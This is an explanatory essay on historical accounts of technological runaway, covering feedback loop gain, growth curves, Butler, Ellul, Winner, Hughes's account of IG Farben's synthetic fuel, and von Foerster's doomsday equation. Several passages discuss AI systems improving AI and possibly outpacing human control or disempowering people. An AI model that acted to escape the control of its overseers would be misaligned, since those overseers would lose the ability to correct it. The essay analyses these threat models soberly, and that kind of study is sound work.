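# Historical accounts of technological runaway and loss of control

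## What a story of technological runaway claims

Technological runaway is a process in which a technology drives its own growth and outpaces the means of stopping it. Writers since the nineteenth century have seen it in machinery as a whole, in nuclear chain reactions and in self-copying programs. Writers today most often see it in artificial intelligence (AI), and worry that AI systems will take over the work of building better AI systems. The wider theme of "technics out of control" is older. Elkus, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), finds it in at least several centuries of writing.

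Many accounts of technological runaway share a picture in which people push a technology uphill with money and labour until it passes the crest, and it then rolls on by itself, faster than anyone can run after it. The picture is a composite of what many people have written. It combines four claims: people must push at first, there is a crest, the process drives itself beyond the crest, and then nobody can stop it. Gravity links these claims on a real hill, but in technology one can be true without the next, so showing one does not establish the next.

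### Where the claims come apart

Human effort can improve a technology for a very long time without reaching the point where it runs away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier measurements in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI fit this pattern until recently. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic writes that humans drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history. Anthropic now delegates a growing share of the work to AI systems, but adds that a system able to build its own successor unaided "is not inevitable".

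A technology can cross a threshold without starting a runaway. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, describes the hypothesis that AI systems able to handle the whole cycle of AI development would mark a "critical threshold" and set off a "runaway feedback loop". Such systems would make human researchers optional, but progress would not necessarily accelerate on its own. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "R&D automatability", which means that AI can match human researchers at equal cost, from "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in staff or computing power. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, AI systems could do all the research and each doubling of their efficiency would still take longer than the last.

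A process that drives itself may still be easy to stop. When a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, which comes out louder and enters the microphone again. Within a second or two the room fills with a howl, but anyone near the plug can end it. Such a process can also end on its own. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a mathematical model in which AI research enters a self-amplifying phase and later leaves it because the remaining improvements become too hard to find. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly argues that if the effort needed for each improvement rises along with the AI's ability, that ability may level off.

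People can also lose control of a technology that is not running away. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued this in his book *Autonomous Technology*. On Elkus's reading, people take up a technology to improve their lives, come to depend on it, and end up maintaining it whether or not it serves them. A small example is the user who works around a program's faults for so long that the faults become features. Elkus finds this the darkest of the accounts, partly because nothing in it has to multiply or accelerate.

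People discussing AI now often move between these claims without distinguishing them. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, looked at how people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean growth with no human involvement. Two people can therefore agree that recursive self-improvement "has begun" but disagree about how strong the feedback is and whether humans are still involved.

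### Loop gain, threshold and brake

In positive feedback, the output of a process increases the input to its next round. "Positive" does not mean that the result is good. A thermostat works by negative feedback, which counteracts a change in temperature. Loop gain is the number of new units each unit causes in one round. The units can be infections, copies of a program, or small improvements to a research tool.

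Suppose a process starts with an input of 100 and has a loop gain of 0.9. The first round yields 90 more units, the next 81, and the next about 73. The whole series, including the initial 100, adds up to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000. Feedback has multiplied the original input tenfold, but the process still dies out. With a loop gain of 1.1, the rounds yield 110, 121, 133 and so on. The 24th round yields about 985, and in this arithmetic the growth never stops. The threshold is a loop gain of 1, above which the process keeps growing without further input from outside.

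It is hard to tell from the output alone which side of the threshold a process is on. The table includes a third case, in which the loop gain is 0.9 and someone adds 100 new units every round.

| Round | Gain 0.9, one push | Gain 0.9, 100 added every round | Gain 1.1, one push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 35 | 686 | 259 |
| 20 | 12 | 891 | 673 |
| 24 | 8 | 928 | 985 |
| 30 | 4 | 962 | 1,745 |
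| 40 | 1 | 987 | 4,526 |

Until round 24, the process that depends on constant pushing is ahead of the one that drives itself, so an onlooker at round 10 would mistake it for the runaway. Burtsev similarly concludes that in AI, money, computing power and human effort can produce fast progress without self-amplification, while a self-amplifying process can start too slowly for anyone to distinguish it from ordinary acceleration. To tell the two apart, one has to know what would happen if the pushing stopped, which the steepness of a benchmark curve alone doesn't show.

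The answer also depends on how much one counts as part of the loop. Suppose two laboratories read each other's papers, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Either laboratory alone has a loop gain of 0.7, so its progress would gradually stop, but together they have a gain of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Burtsev proves more generally that a whole research field can be above the threshold when no organisation in it is.

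A brake is whatever can lower the loop gain or stop the process, and its effect depends on how soon it acts. If a regulator's brake cuts the loop gain from 1.1 to 0.9 in one step after round 10, about 2,300 more units still appear before the process dies out. If the same brake takes hold after round 24, nearly 8,900 more appear.

Writers on runaway often leave out how long 24 rounds last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats "generation time", the time a process needs to go once around its loop, as central. With a microphone 30 metres from the speaker, one round takes about a tenth of a second, so 24 rounds are over before most people could unplug the system. Many of the loops through which AI could improve AI take months or years per round. At six months a round, 24 rounds take twelve years, which is long enough to pass a law. The paper also mentions possible restrictions,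 including monthly limits on gains in AI capability and enforced pauses at set levels. Some of these would slow the process without changing the loop gain, which is useful only if somebody has a stronger restriction to prepare in the extra time.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 100, 200, 300. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. The loop with a gain of 1.1 grows this way and doubles roughly every seven rounds. Even a quantity that doubles once a century grows exponentially, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast".

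In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five and the third two and a half, and the pattern continues, every later doubling falls within twenty years of the start, and the formula reaches infinity at the twenty-year mark. Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth all follow from one equation, in which the speed of growth equals a constant times *A*^p, where *A* is the current level. Growth is linear when p = 0, because the level then has no effect on the speed, exponential when p = 1, and hyperbolic when p is above 1.

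No physical quantity becomes infinite, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinity as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take effect before that date. The curve then usually flattens into an S, though perhaps only after the quantity has grown a thousandfold or a millionfold, which makes the limit less reassuring.

A loop gain above 1 is enough for growth, but Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if staff and computing power stayed fixed. This would happen if a 1 per cent rise in the efficiency of AI software raised the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. If the speed rose by exactly 1 per cent, growth would be exponential. If it rose by less, growth would slow and, in their word, fizzle. They judge that present feedback is too weak to meet their condition, though it seems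 to be getting stronger. AI capabilities could therefore be growing exponentially today because budgets keep increasing, without meeting that condition.

### The disobedient creation

Writers on runaway technology often cite much older stories about a creation that turns on its maker. These stories are mostly about command, and less about growth than one might expect.

The golem of Jewish legend comes closest to technological runaway. The scholar Gelbin traces the first outline of the modern tale to a letter by the Christian poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674. In it, the golem is a clay servant who starts out very small and grows a little every day until he is stronger than his makers. But his size does not make him grow, and his makers can stop him. In the Jewish Virtual Library's account, they must return him to dust before he overpowers them. At the dedication of a new computer in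 Rehovot, Israel, in 1965, the scholar Gershom Scholem compared the machine with the golem of Prague, as the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* recounts.

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," a novice enchants a broom to do his work and finds that he cannot make it stop. He chops it in half with an axe, and then two brooms flood the house. The brooms multiply only because he chops one in half, so the story is about being unable to stop a process rather than about a process that grows on its own.

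The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* is a single being that neither grows nor multiplies. Runaway becomes a concern only when Frankenstein destroys the mate he has begun to make for it, because he fears the pair would have children. According to Penguin Random House's page on Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, the book invokes Frankenstein and Prometheus to suggest a permanent bondage to our own inventions, which is again the worry about dependence.

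A disobedient machine can do great harm without multiplying or growing stronger. A runaway process, such as mould spreading on bread, needs no will or misunderstood order. Both dangers can occur in one system, as many people fear will happen with AI, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Hills, flywheels and takeoffs

People in and around the AI industry have their own images of this kind, which imply different claims. The blogger Scott Alexander, on his site Astral Codex Ten, began a 2023 discussion of AI forecasts with Mount Everest. Its face is gradual and continuous, he wrote, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. He was describing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs to all of them in about three years, with no sudden jump. Because the long slope has no tipping point, it is a better image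 than the crest for a process whose loop gain rises slowly over years. It is also more worrying, because the skier gets no signal at the last good place to stop.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed a company event in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Futurists use "singularity" to mean a point at which technological change becomes explosive. But Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes it to mean "the era that we're in", which would mean he was claiming very little.

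Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used several images in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", that the economic value of AI had started a "flywheel" of spending on infrastructure, and that humanity is climbing a long exponential arc that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. These images do not fit together very well. A flywheel gives back slightly less energy than was put into it, so strictly speaking its loop gain is below 1, but Altman means a stronger loop in which AI earns money that pays for more AI. The arc he describes is smooth and has no peak.

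"Takeoff" is the most common of these words, and its meaning is the least settled. Fortune (2025) explained it as the moment AI begins to improve itself. Alexander uses it for the whole period in which AI speeds up AI research, and distinguishes a slow takeoff, where AI's help grows gradually, from a fast one, where a single insight carries AI past human level. An aircraft must reach a certain speed to leave the ground, but its engines burn fuel throughout the flight and a pilot steers it. The metaphor therefore doesn't imply that the process drives itself or that nobody can stop it, although people often use the word as if it implied both.

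Four questions help clarify what a runaway story claims beneath its imagery, whatever the technology. Who is driving the process, and would it continue if they stopped? What feeds back into the process, and which people does it pass through on the way? Where is the threshold, and could anyone tell that the process had crossed it? How long would it take to slow or stop the process, compared with the time it takes to complete another cycle?

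## Machines that grow through the people who serve them

Samuel Butler worked out an early theory of machines that outgrow their makers while he was a young Englishman living in New Zealand's sheep country. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, recounts that he obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius.

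### Butler's breeding machines

Butler took the lever as the ancestor of all machinery and traced the line down to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of his day. He wrote that animals and plants advance very slowly by comparison. Darwin had explained how species change through natural selection, in which the individuals best suited to their surroundings leave the most offspring. Butler proposed that machines are selected for their usefulness to people, who copy and improve the ones that serve them and drop the ones that don't. Clocks might one day go extinct because people prefer watches.

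Butler argued that machines can't reproduce on their own but do so through people, who build, fuel and repair them and turn worn-out ones into new ones. People do this willingly because it is in their interest. Better machines get more attention, so more people spend their working lives making and tending machines, and the machines improve further, even if nobody wants them to dominate.

In Butler's account, the pushing never stops because the people who push are part of the loop. Machines together with the people who profit from them could have a loop gain above 1, whereas machines on their own have a loop gain of zero, because a steam engine left in a field produces no steam engines. Butler allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines", and he pointed out that machinery already helped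 to make machinery. But he thought that day was very remote, and his argument did not depend on machines reproducing by themselves.

He expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, well fed and kindly treated, because the machines would still depend on people. Humans would live comfortably but no longer be in charge, which is close to what writers on AI now call gradual disempowerment.

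Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine and return humanity to its primeval condition. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he added, the objection proved that people were already slaves. But a weaver who keeps her loom because it feeds her family has shown only that she would rather not give it up. Butler treated this unwillingness as inability, and later writers on runaway have often done the same.

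Nine years later Butler worked the letter into a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator finds a country that gave up machinery five centuries earlier, and he translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded it to do so. The treatise's imaginary author fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He reckons that conscious life has existed for perhaps twenty million years, while machines have made their great advances in the last thousand. He therefore wants people to destroy the most advanced machines now, while they are still harmless.

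He also examines the part people play in how machines operate and reproduce. He notes that when one train whistles and another backs away, the warning passes through a driver's ears, and he asks what will happen once machines can hear for themselves. He answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system by pointing out that red clover reproduces, even though it needs a bumble-bee to set seed.

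In Butler's story, the Erewhonians acted on the treatise. Their civil war reportedly halved the population, and the anti-machinists won it using newly invented weapons. They wrecked the more complicated machines, burned engineers' workshops and books on mechanics, and quarrelled for years over a washerwoman's mangle before banning everything invented in the previous 271 years. They failed to destroy the knowledge, since antiquarians three centuries later could work out what the surviving machines had been for. The ban held because people no longer wanted machines.

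It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant all this. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that his target was another book's "specious misuse of analogy". If so, the machine chapters are partly a demonstration of how far a writer can carry an analogy without being challenged.

### The same machines as limbs

Butler also argued the opposite view. In "Lucubratio Ebria", a newspaper piece of 29 July 1865 collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, he rebuked "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, for treating machines as animals. He now wrote that machines are extra limbs. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of a man's memory, and a train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. In *Erewhon* he gave this view to a second author, who answers the first and whose side loses the war.

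There is positive feedback here too. An ape carries a stick and gradually comes to walk upright. It finds that the stick also works as a club, and then as a lever. As it handles more things, it notices more and thinks of further tools. Butler believed that this was why human societies never settle into a fixed form, as a beehive does. But the thing that grows is now the person together with the tools. The tools are part of the person, as legs are, so it makes no sense to ask whether they will overtake him.

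In Butler's account, access to these mechanical limbs depended on wealth. A rich man in New Zealand could attach part of a steamship to himself and go to England whenever he liked. Butler concluded, half joking, that the real varieties of the human species were the rich and the poor.

Both descriptions fit the same railway, and counting machines could not show which is right, but it would help to know whether people can stop using them. Anyone can leave an umbrella at home, but if a city that has grown up around its pumps and trains shut them off for a month, people would die. The fear in Butler's first letter is therefore more plausible for large systems than for single devices, and twentieth-century theorists of runaway wrote mostly about such systems.

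### Techniques that call for more techniques

In *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about "technique" rather than living machines. He used the word for any method that people have refined for efficiency, so a filing system or an advertising campaign counts as much as a lathe. Ellul held that technique grows by "self-augmentation", which works in two ways.

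Ellul concluded that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and tends to multiply rather than add up. A new technique opens the way to others, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. It also creates problems that people can solve only with more technique. Cars cause traffic jams, which lead to traffic lights, which need engineers and computers to time them. Thousands of people make small improvements for their own reasons, and the total grows without anyone planning the whole.

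Multiplying would require a loop gain above 1, which Ellul assumed but did not measure. He also named no threshold like the "take-off" that the economist Walt Rostow soon afterwards proposed for whole economies.

In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, the American historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991) recounts how nineteenth-century shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and later installed electric motors and lights. The iron and the motors disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns were meanwhile gaining range, so a small compass error now produced a large miss. By the eve of the First World War, several inventors, among them Elmer Sperry, had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the Earth's rotation rather than magnetism.

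This is self-augmentation much as Ellul described it, but Hughes concluded that new faults keep appearing as long as people keep changing parts of the system, and that the openings for invention disappear once the system is in equilibrium. He also noted that an arms race funded the research. A long run of problems and fixes can therefore come from a loop gain below 1 and continued outside funding, like the process in the table above that receives 100 new units every round. To rule this out, Ellul would have had to show that the fixes would continue after the funding stopped.

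Ellul also argued more broadly that neither politics nor moral values steer modern technique any longer, according to Wha-Chul Son's encyclopedia entry on autonomous technology. In this view, efficiency replaces human well-being as the goal, though people are often vague about what efficiency means. Technique becomes fully autonomous when people stop feeling uneasy about it. Late in life, Ellul saw only one freedom left, an "ethics of non-power", which means deciding not to do everything one can do. This ethic can restrain technique only as quickly as individuals change their minds.

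### Ends that follow the means

Langdon Winner, who worried about dependence, put less weight on growth. In the introduction to *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he wrote that people would still face many problems about technology even if nobody ever made another breakthrough, and he thought they lacked their bearings.

Son describes two of his mechanisms. The first is the technological imperative, in which existing technology forces further decisions on people. A country with nuclear power stations must find somewhere to put the waste, whatever its citizens now think of nuclear power. The second is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Son's example is the development of space projects, where this could easily happen because an agency that has built a heavy rocket and trained thousands of people to launch it will tend to look for missions that need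 one.

In Winner's fuller account, large organisations do this by securing their own markets, influencing the bodies that are supposed to regulate them, and searching for a mission that suits their equipment. People usually stop a project because it no longer serves its purpose, and they lose that reason to stop if somebody keeps finding new purposes for it.

Winner admired Ellul but thought he had left out human agency. Winner argued that people let technology get out of control by treating political choices as merely technical ones. He called technology only "semiautonomous", meaning that it drifts without a fixed direction but has no life of its own. He therefore wanted forms of technology that give the public more say and that people can still alter later.

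### From fertiliser to motor fuel

Hughes had already studied BASF, a chemical company that seems to have gone through something like this. His 1969 article *Technological Momentum in History* follows hydrogenation in Germany from 1898 to 1933. Hydrogenation means combining a substance with hydrogen, in this case under great heat and pressure. In 1925 BASF merged with other chemical firms to form IG Farben.

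In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber built an apparatus that made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and by September 1913 Carl Bosch of BASF had turned this into an industrial process for making fertiliser. Ammonia is also used to make explosives, so the First World War made its production urgent. In 1916 BASF built a second ammonia works at Leuna in central Germany (Baumann, 1996, *Die Geschichte der Benzinsynthese in den Leunawerken und ihre ökologischen Folgeerscheinungen*). According to Schoenemann, the plant installed there by 1917 could produce 100,000 tons of nitrogen a year, for which it needed 30,000 cubic metres of hydrogen every hour.

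Demand for explosives ended with the war, but BASF still had the compressors, steel reactors and catalysts, and a large staff who knew how to run them. In 1923 it took the short step of using them to make methanol, an industrial alcohol, from hydrogen and carbon monoxide. *High-Pressure High-Temperature Technology* (Krase, 1930) listed three industries that worked at high pressures and temperatures: synthetic ammonia, synthetic methanol and the hydrogenation of petroleum.

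Petrol was the next step. Before the war Friedrich Bergius had found a way to turn coal into oil with hydrogen under pressure, but his process was not ready for industry. BASF took it over in 1925. According to *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984), the staff at Leuna solved the main problems with the process in 1925 and 1926 and began developing it commercially. By 1927 Leuna was selling petrol made from brown coal.

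New American oil fields and the Depression then brought down the price of natural petrol, when IG Farben had already spent a fortune on the synthetic kind. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the company's directors after the Second World War. In the trial records, reproduced by the Mazal Library, a prosecutor puts the losses on hydrogenation before December 1933 at more than 300 million reichsmarks. The witness replies that this sum includes the cost of experiments.

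By 1932 IG Farben's synthetic fuel business depended on politics, because duties on fuel protected it. Newspapers were calling for lower duties and blaming Leuna for the price of petrol, according to a document in the Mazal Library records. The Nazi press attacked the programme too. That year Heinrich Bütefisch and Heinrich Gattineau of IG Farben met Hitler, who assured them that the attacks would stop and he would support synthetic fuel, according to trial papers in the same library. Hitler took power in January 1933. On 14 December 1933 the company signed a contract with the Reich Ministry of Economics that guaranteed the price and sales volume of its synthetic petrol.

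The contract removed a limit the company had set for itself. A Farben witness quoted by the Mazal Library recalled telling Gottfried Feder, a state secretary in the new government, that Leuna had to keep its output at about 100,000 tons of petrol a year for financial reasons. By 1940 its capacity was 600,000 tons, according to *Characteristics of hydrogenation works*, a technical report on the German plants. The company had meanwhile helped to found a second synthetic-fuel producer, Brabag, licensed its patents to the new firm, and developed aviation petrol for the air force, according to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*.

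Hughes's explanation was technological momentum: the money, equipment and skilled people that IG Farben had gathered for one product gave it strong reasons to make the next, and eventually to deal with a government that would buy it. Another explanation is that Germany had plenty of coal and very little oil, which *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) treats as the starting point of the effort. Some German firm might well have tried to make petrol from coal even without an ammonia works behind it. But the oil shortage explains less well why IG Farben took the lead, or why it carried on after cheap petrol had flooded the market.

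A partisan German account reproduced by the Mazal Library says that the men behind Leuna petrol acted from 1926 to 1932 as if someone were driving them on, though nobody was, and both the supervisory board and the government would have accepted a slower pace. The writer attributes the "mysterious haste" to historic compulsion and to the restlessness of Bosch and his colleague Carl Krauch. He was plainly glorifying them, so his account proves little about motives, but it suggests that the pressure came from inside the company.

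This growth was not self-sustaining. By 1932 hydrogenation was losing money, and the government could probably have ended it by abolishing the fuel duties. Momentum makes a moving body hard to stop, but friction still slows it unless something keeps pushing. The 1933 contract provided a new push, which the directors had a strong motive to seek because of their earlier investment.

### Momentum and how people break it

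Hughes and Ellul both described technology that seems to carry people along, but Ellul thought this force belongs to modern technique as such, while Hughes thought a particular system acquires it over time. A new system has few employees, little capital and no political allies, so its surroundings shape it easily. As it grows, it begins to shape them. Zachary (2015) describes the wider programme that Hughes pursued with Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch in the 1980s, which treated technology as both shaping and shaped by institutions, politics, economics and culture.

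If systems acquire momentum, some will have more of it than others. Hughes found that Sperry seldom met an established manufacturer willing to abandon products in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital. Sperry therefore set up new institutions to make and sell his inventions. The technology changed even though the old firms were as tied to their existing products as Ellul would have predicted.

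People can also break momentum. In a later essay, Hughes gave the example of the American car industry, which had long been committed to large cars. After the 1973 oil embargo, petrol prices rose and buyers turned to small imported cars, while environmental campaigners won pollution and fuel economy laws that the manufacturers had opposed. The manufacturers changed course because several parts of the system came under pressure at once. The change wasn't permanent, and *Momentum*, a web page by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, uses the same industry as an example of momentum continuing, since its later commitment to large vehicles seemed to have led it into a dead end.

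The two accounts differ on when people can best slow a technology. In Ellul's account, there is no especially good moment. In Hughes's, a small intervention may be enough while a system is young, but later it takes pressure in several places at once. Hughes argued in *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, that technology is "quite tamable", and gave the example of Victorian England, where nervous small-town councils held up electrification for years.

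### Who is doing the choosing?

A common complaint about all such theories is that they obscure human choices, because if technology is out of control, nobody in particular is responsible for it. Hughes explained IG Farben's history in terms of technological momentum, but that history included decisions by particular people, such as Bütefisch and Gattineau, who visited Hitler in 1932. The Nuremberg tribunal judged the same history by what named defendants had done.

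Historians of technology have added examples of people choosing their technology. Son gives the standard example of the bicycle, which Pinch and Bijker studied. In the nineteenth century, a model with a huge front wheel competed with the design people ride today. The modern design became standard because people began to see the bicycle as transport and no longer mainly as sport, not because of an inner drive towards efficiency. The English town councils are a stronger example, since they were political bodies that stopped a major technology for years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is stronger still, because governments agreed to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons that were destroying the ozone layer even though refrigerators and spray cans all over the world depended on them.

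Ellul's defenders can reply that, as Son explains, he was writing about the whole ensemble of techniques rather than particular devices such as bicycles, and that choosing between devices does not change the ensemble's general direction. Even the ozone case lends him some support. Manufacturers replaced chlorofluorocarbons largely with other synthetic chemicals, many of which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. The regulation worked, but it also led to new technical problems and solutions.

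But this reply makes the theory hard to refute, because no single technology that people stop, delay or redirect can count against it. Butler's letter had the same weakness, since he took a refusal to smash the machines as proof of slavery. A testable version of Ellul's claim would have to cover the total amount of technique, for instance by stating that restrictions in one place always lead to at least as much new technique elsewhere. Electrification in the English towns fits such a claim because it did eventually come, but the theory doesn't count the years of delay as a gain for the towns.

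Winner's position is easier to defend because he conceded more. He agreed that people produce all technology and that devices reflect a broad range of social needs. His complaint is that nobody firmly controls the combined result. A town council can choose its street lamps and a company can choose its next product, but no one may have chosen the society that all these decisions produce. The mystification objection doesn't apply here, since Winner already blames people for the drift.

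Son adds that people choose freely among computer programs, but in the belief that progress in computing is inevitable, and that political programmes and school systems around the world rest on the same belief. If he is right, the belief helps drive technology forward, and so do writers who tell people that nobody can stop it. But that progress would slow if people stopped believing it was inevitable, which is roughly how Butler's Erewhonians kept their ban.

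### Engineers as agents of mutation

Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for forty years, has revived Butler's comparison with evolution. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee says he used to think of his programs as his own deliberate creations. He now calls this view "digital creationism", after the belief that a designer made every species on purpose. He argues that what an engineer makes depends more on the available programming languages, libraries and other tools than on any decision the engineer takes, and that its success depends on the culture that receives it. Engineers supply variations, like mutations in biology, and users and circumstances select among them.

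He illustrates this with the French philosopher Alain's example of fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy each new boat from an older one. A bad boat sinks, so nobody copies it, and in that sense the sea shapes the design. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its software engineers did, and Facebook changes its users in return.

This makes him doubtful about most regulation. He says privacy laws assume that changing companies' behaviour will protect privacy, and that they have produced small print and pop-ups that people click away. Breaking up monopolies, he thinks, might speed up the mutations. Keeping a human in charge of a machine's decisions helps little if the machine can influence the human. Asked whether people are losing control of technology, he answers that they never had it. But he also thinks technology and culture form a feedback loop, and that intervening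 anywhere in it can change the outcome. So he favours nudges, including incentives, penalties and better public education, and compares them to the gentle pushes that can turn a supertanker.

Lee offers no measurements to support his verdict on privacy laws, and his comparison with mutation is loose. Mutations happen regardless of what the organism needs, but a boatbuilder who sees why a boat sank can change the next one without waiting for more to sink. People can also control things they didn't design. Long before anyone knew about genes, farmers got much of what they wanted from cows, such as more milk, by choosing which animals would have calves.

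The farmer could do this because one person owned the herd and could wait for the next generation. Millions of people choosing software separately can't select that way unless something lets them act together. The English town councils let people act together, and their members did not need to know how to build a dynamo.

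## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Ellul held that technique multiplies, but he gave no figures. Other writers have looked for runaway growth in historical data by fitting a rule to the past and extending it forward. The historian Henry Adams and the physicist Heinz von Foerster each arrived at a date on which the growth would have to end. The economist Walt Rostow instead searched the past for the decades when national economies began to grow by themselves.

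### Henry Adams and the square root of 300

Adams, an American, believed that the power at people's disposal was growing by a "law of acceleration". Using coal as his measure, he roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from it doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Exponential growth like this does not reach infinity on any date.

In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) proposed a steeper rule. He divided history into phases, by analogy with ice, water and steam. He argued that each new force people harness strengthens the attraction between nature's forces and the human mind, which leads people to harness more. In his account, thought changes direction abruptly at a critical point. He placed the last undoubted change around 1600, in the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes.

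To work out how quickly the phases follow one another, he first compared thought to a comet falling towards the sun. He dropped the comparison because he estimated that society's power had grown a thousandfold in the nineteenth century, and no comet accelerates that much. He then used an electrical "law of squares", in which the average motion of each phase is the square of the previous phase's. Under this rule, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before.

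Adams's Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The Religious Phase before it must then have lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last the square root of 300, which he rounded to seventeen and a half years, and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would follow and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years. The Electric Phase would then take 20 years from 2000 and the Ethereal Phase about four and a half, so thought would reach its limit around 2025.

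His arithmetic is correct, but the square root of a length of time depends on the unit used, and there is no historical reason to count in years. The table shows his rule applied to the same 300 years measured in months and in centuries.

| Unit | Religious | Mechanical | Electric | Ethereal | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years (Adams) | 90,000 years | 300 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
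| Months | 1,080,000 years | 300 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 300 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

Even in years, the rule doesn't give an end date. The square root of four is two, the square root of two is about 1.4, and further roots approach one without reaching it. Every later phase would last more than a year, and there could be any number of them. Adams reached a limit because he stopped at the Ethereal Phase.

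He presented all this tentatively, writing that thought might settle into a long stationary period, and that if his arrangement did not agree with the facts, a physicist should assign new values and try again. But he had measured only one phase, and had chosen its boundaries himself. The nearest thing to a check was that 90,000 years came close to the 100,000 he thought anthropologists would want for human thought.

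### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, had more data and a clearer mechanism. On 4 November 1960, he and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a paper on world population, in *Science*.

Most animals compete with each other, so their population growth slows as their numbers rise. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population can then organise itself better against hunger and disease, so growth per person rises with the number of people.

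To test this, the three collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The curve that fitted best was

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the population and *t* the year. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of it. As *t* approaches 2026.87, which falls in mid-November 2026, the divisor shrinks to zero and the population becomes infinite. The paper claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30.

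The predicted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

### Why the equation reaches infinity

The exponent 0.99 is so close to 1 that one can treat it as 1. The mechanism then becomes simple. If growth per person is proportional to the population, it equals *cN*, where *c* is a constant. Total growth is that amount times the number of people:

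d*N*/d*t* = *cN*²

Twice as many people each contribute twice as much, so the population grows four times as fast. Dividing both sides by *N*² gives

(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t* = *c*

The left side is the rate at which 1/*N* falls, so 1/*N* drops by the same amount, *c*, every year. If the population starts at *N*₀, 1/*N* reaches zero after 1/(*cN*₀) years, which means *N* becomes infinite on that date.

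To picture this, suppose people shared the Earth's land equally. In 1960 each of the three billion would have had about 45,500 square metres. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) puts *c* at 5 × 10⁻¹² a year, so each person's share shrinks by about 680 square metres a year and reaches zero after 67 years. Under exponential growth, everyone would lose the same percentage of their land each year and always have some left. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960) refers to this crush in its prediction that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death".

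Any exponent above 1 makes growth hyperbolic, as *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* also shows, so the exponent doesn't have to be exactly 2.

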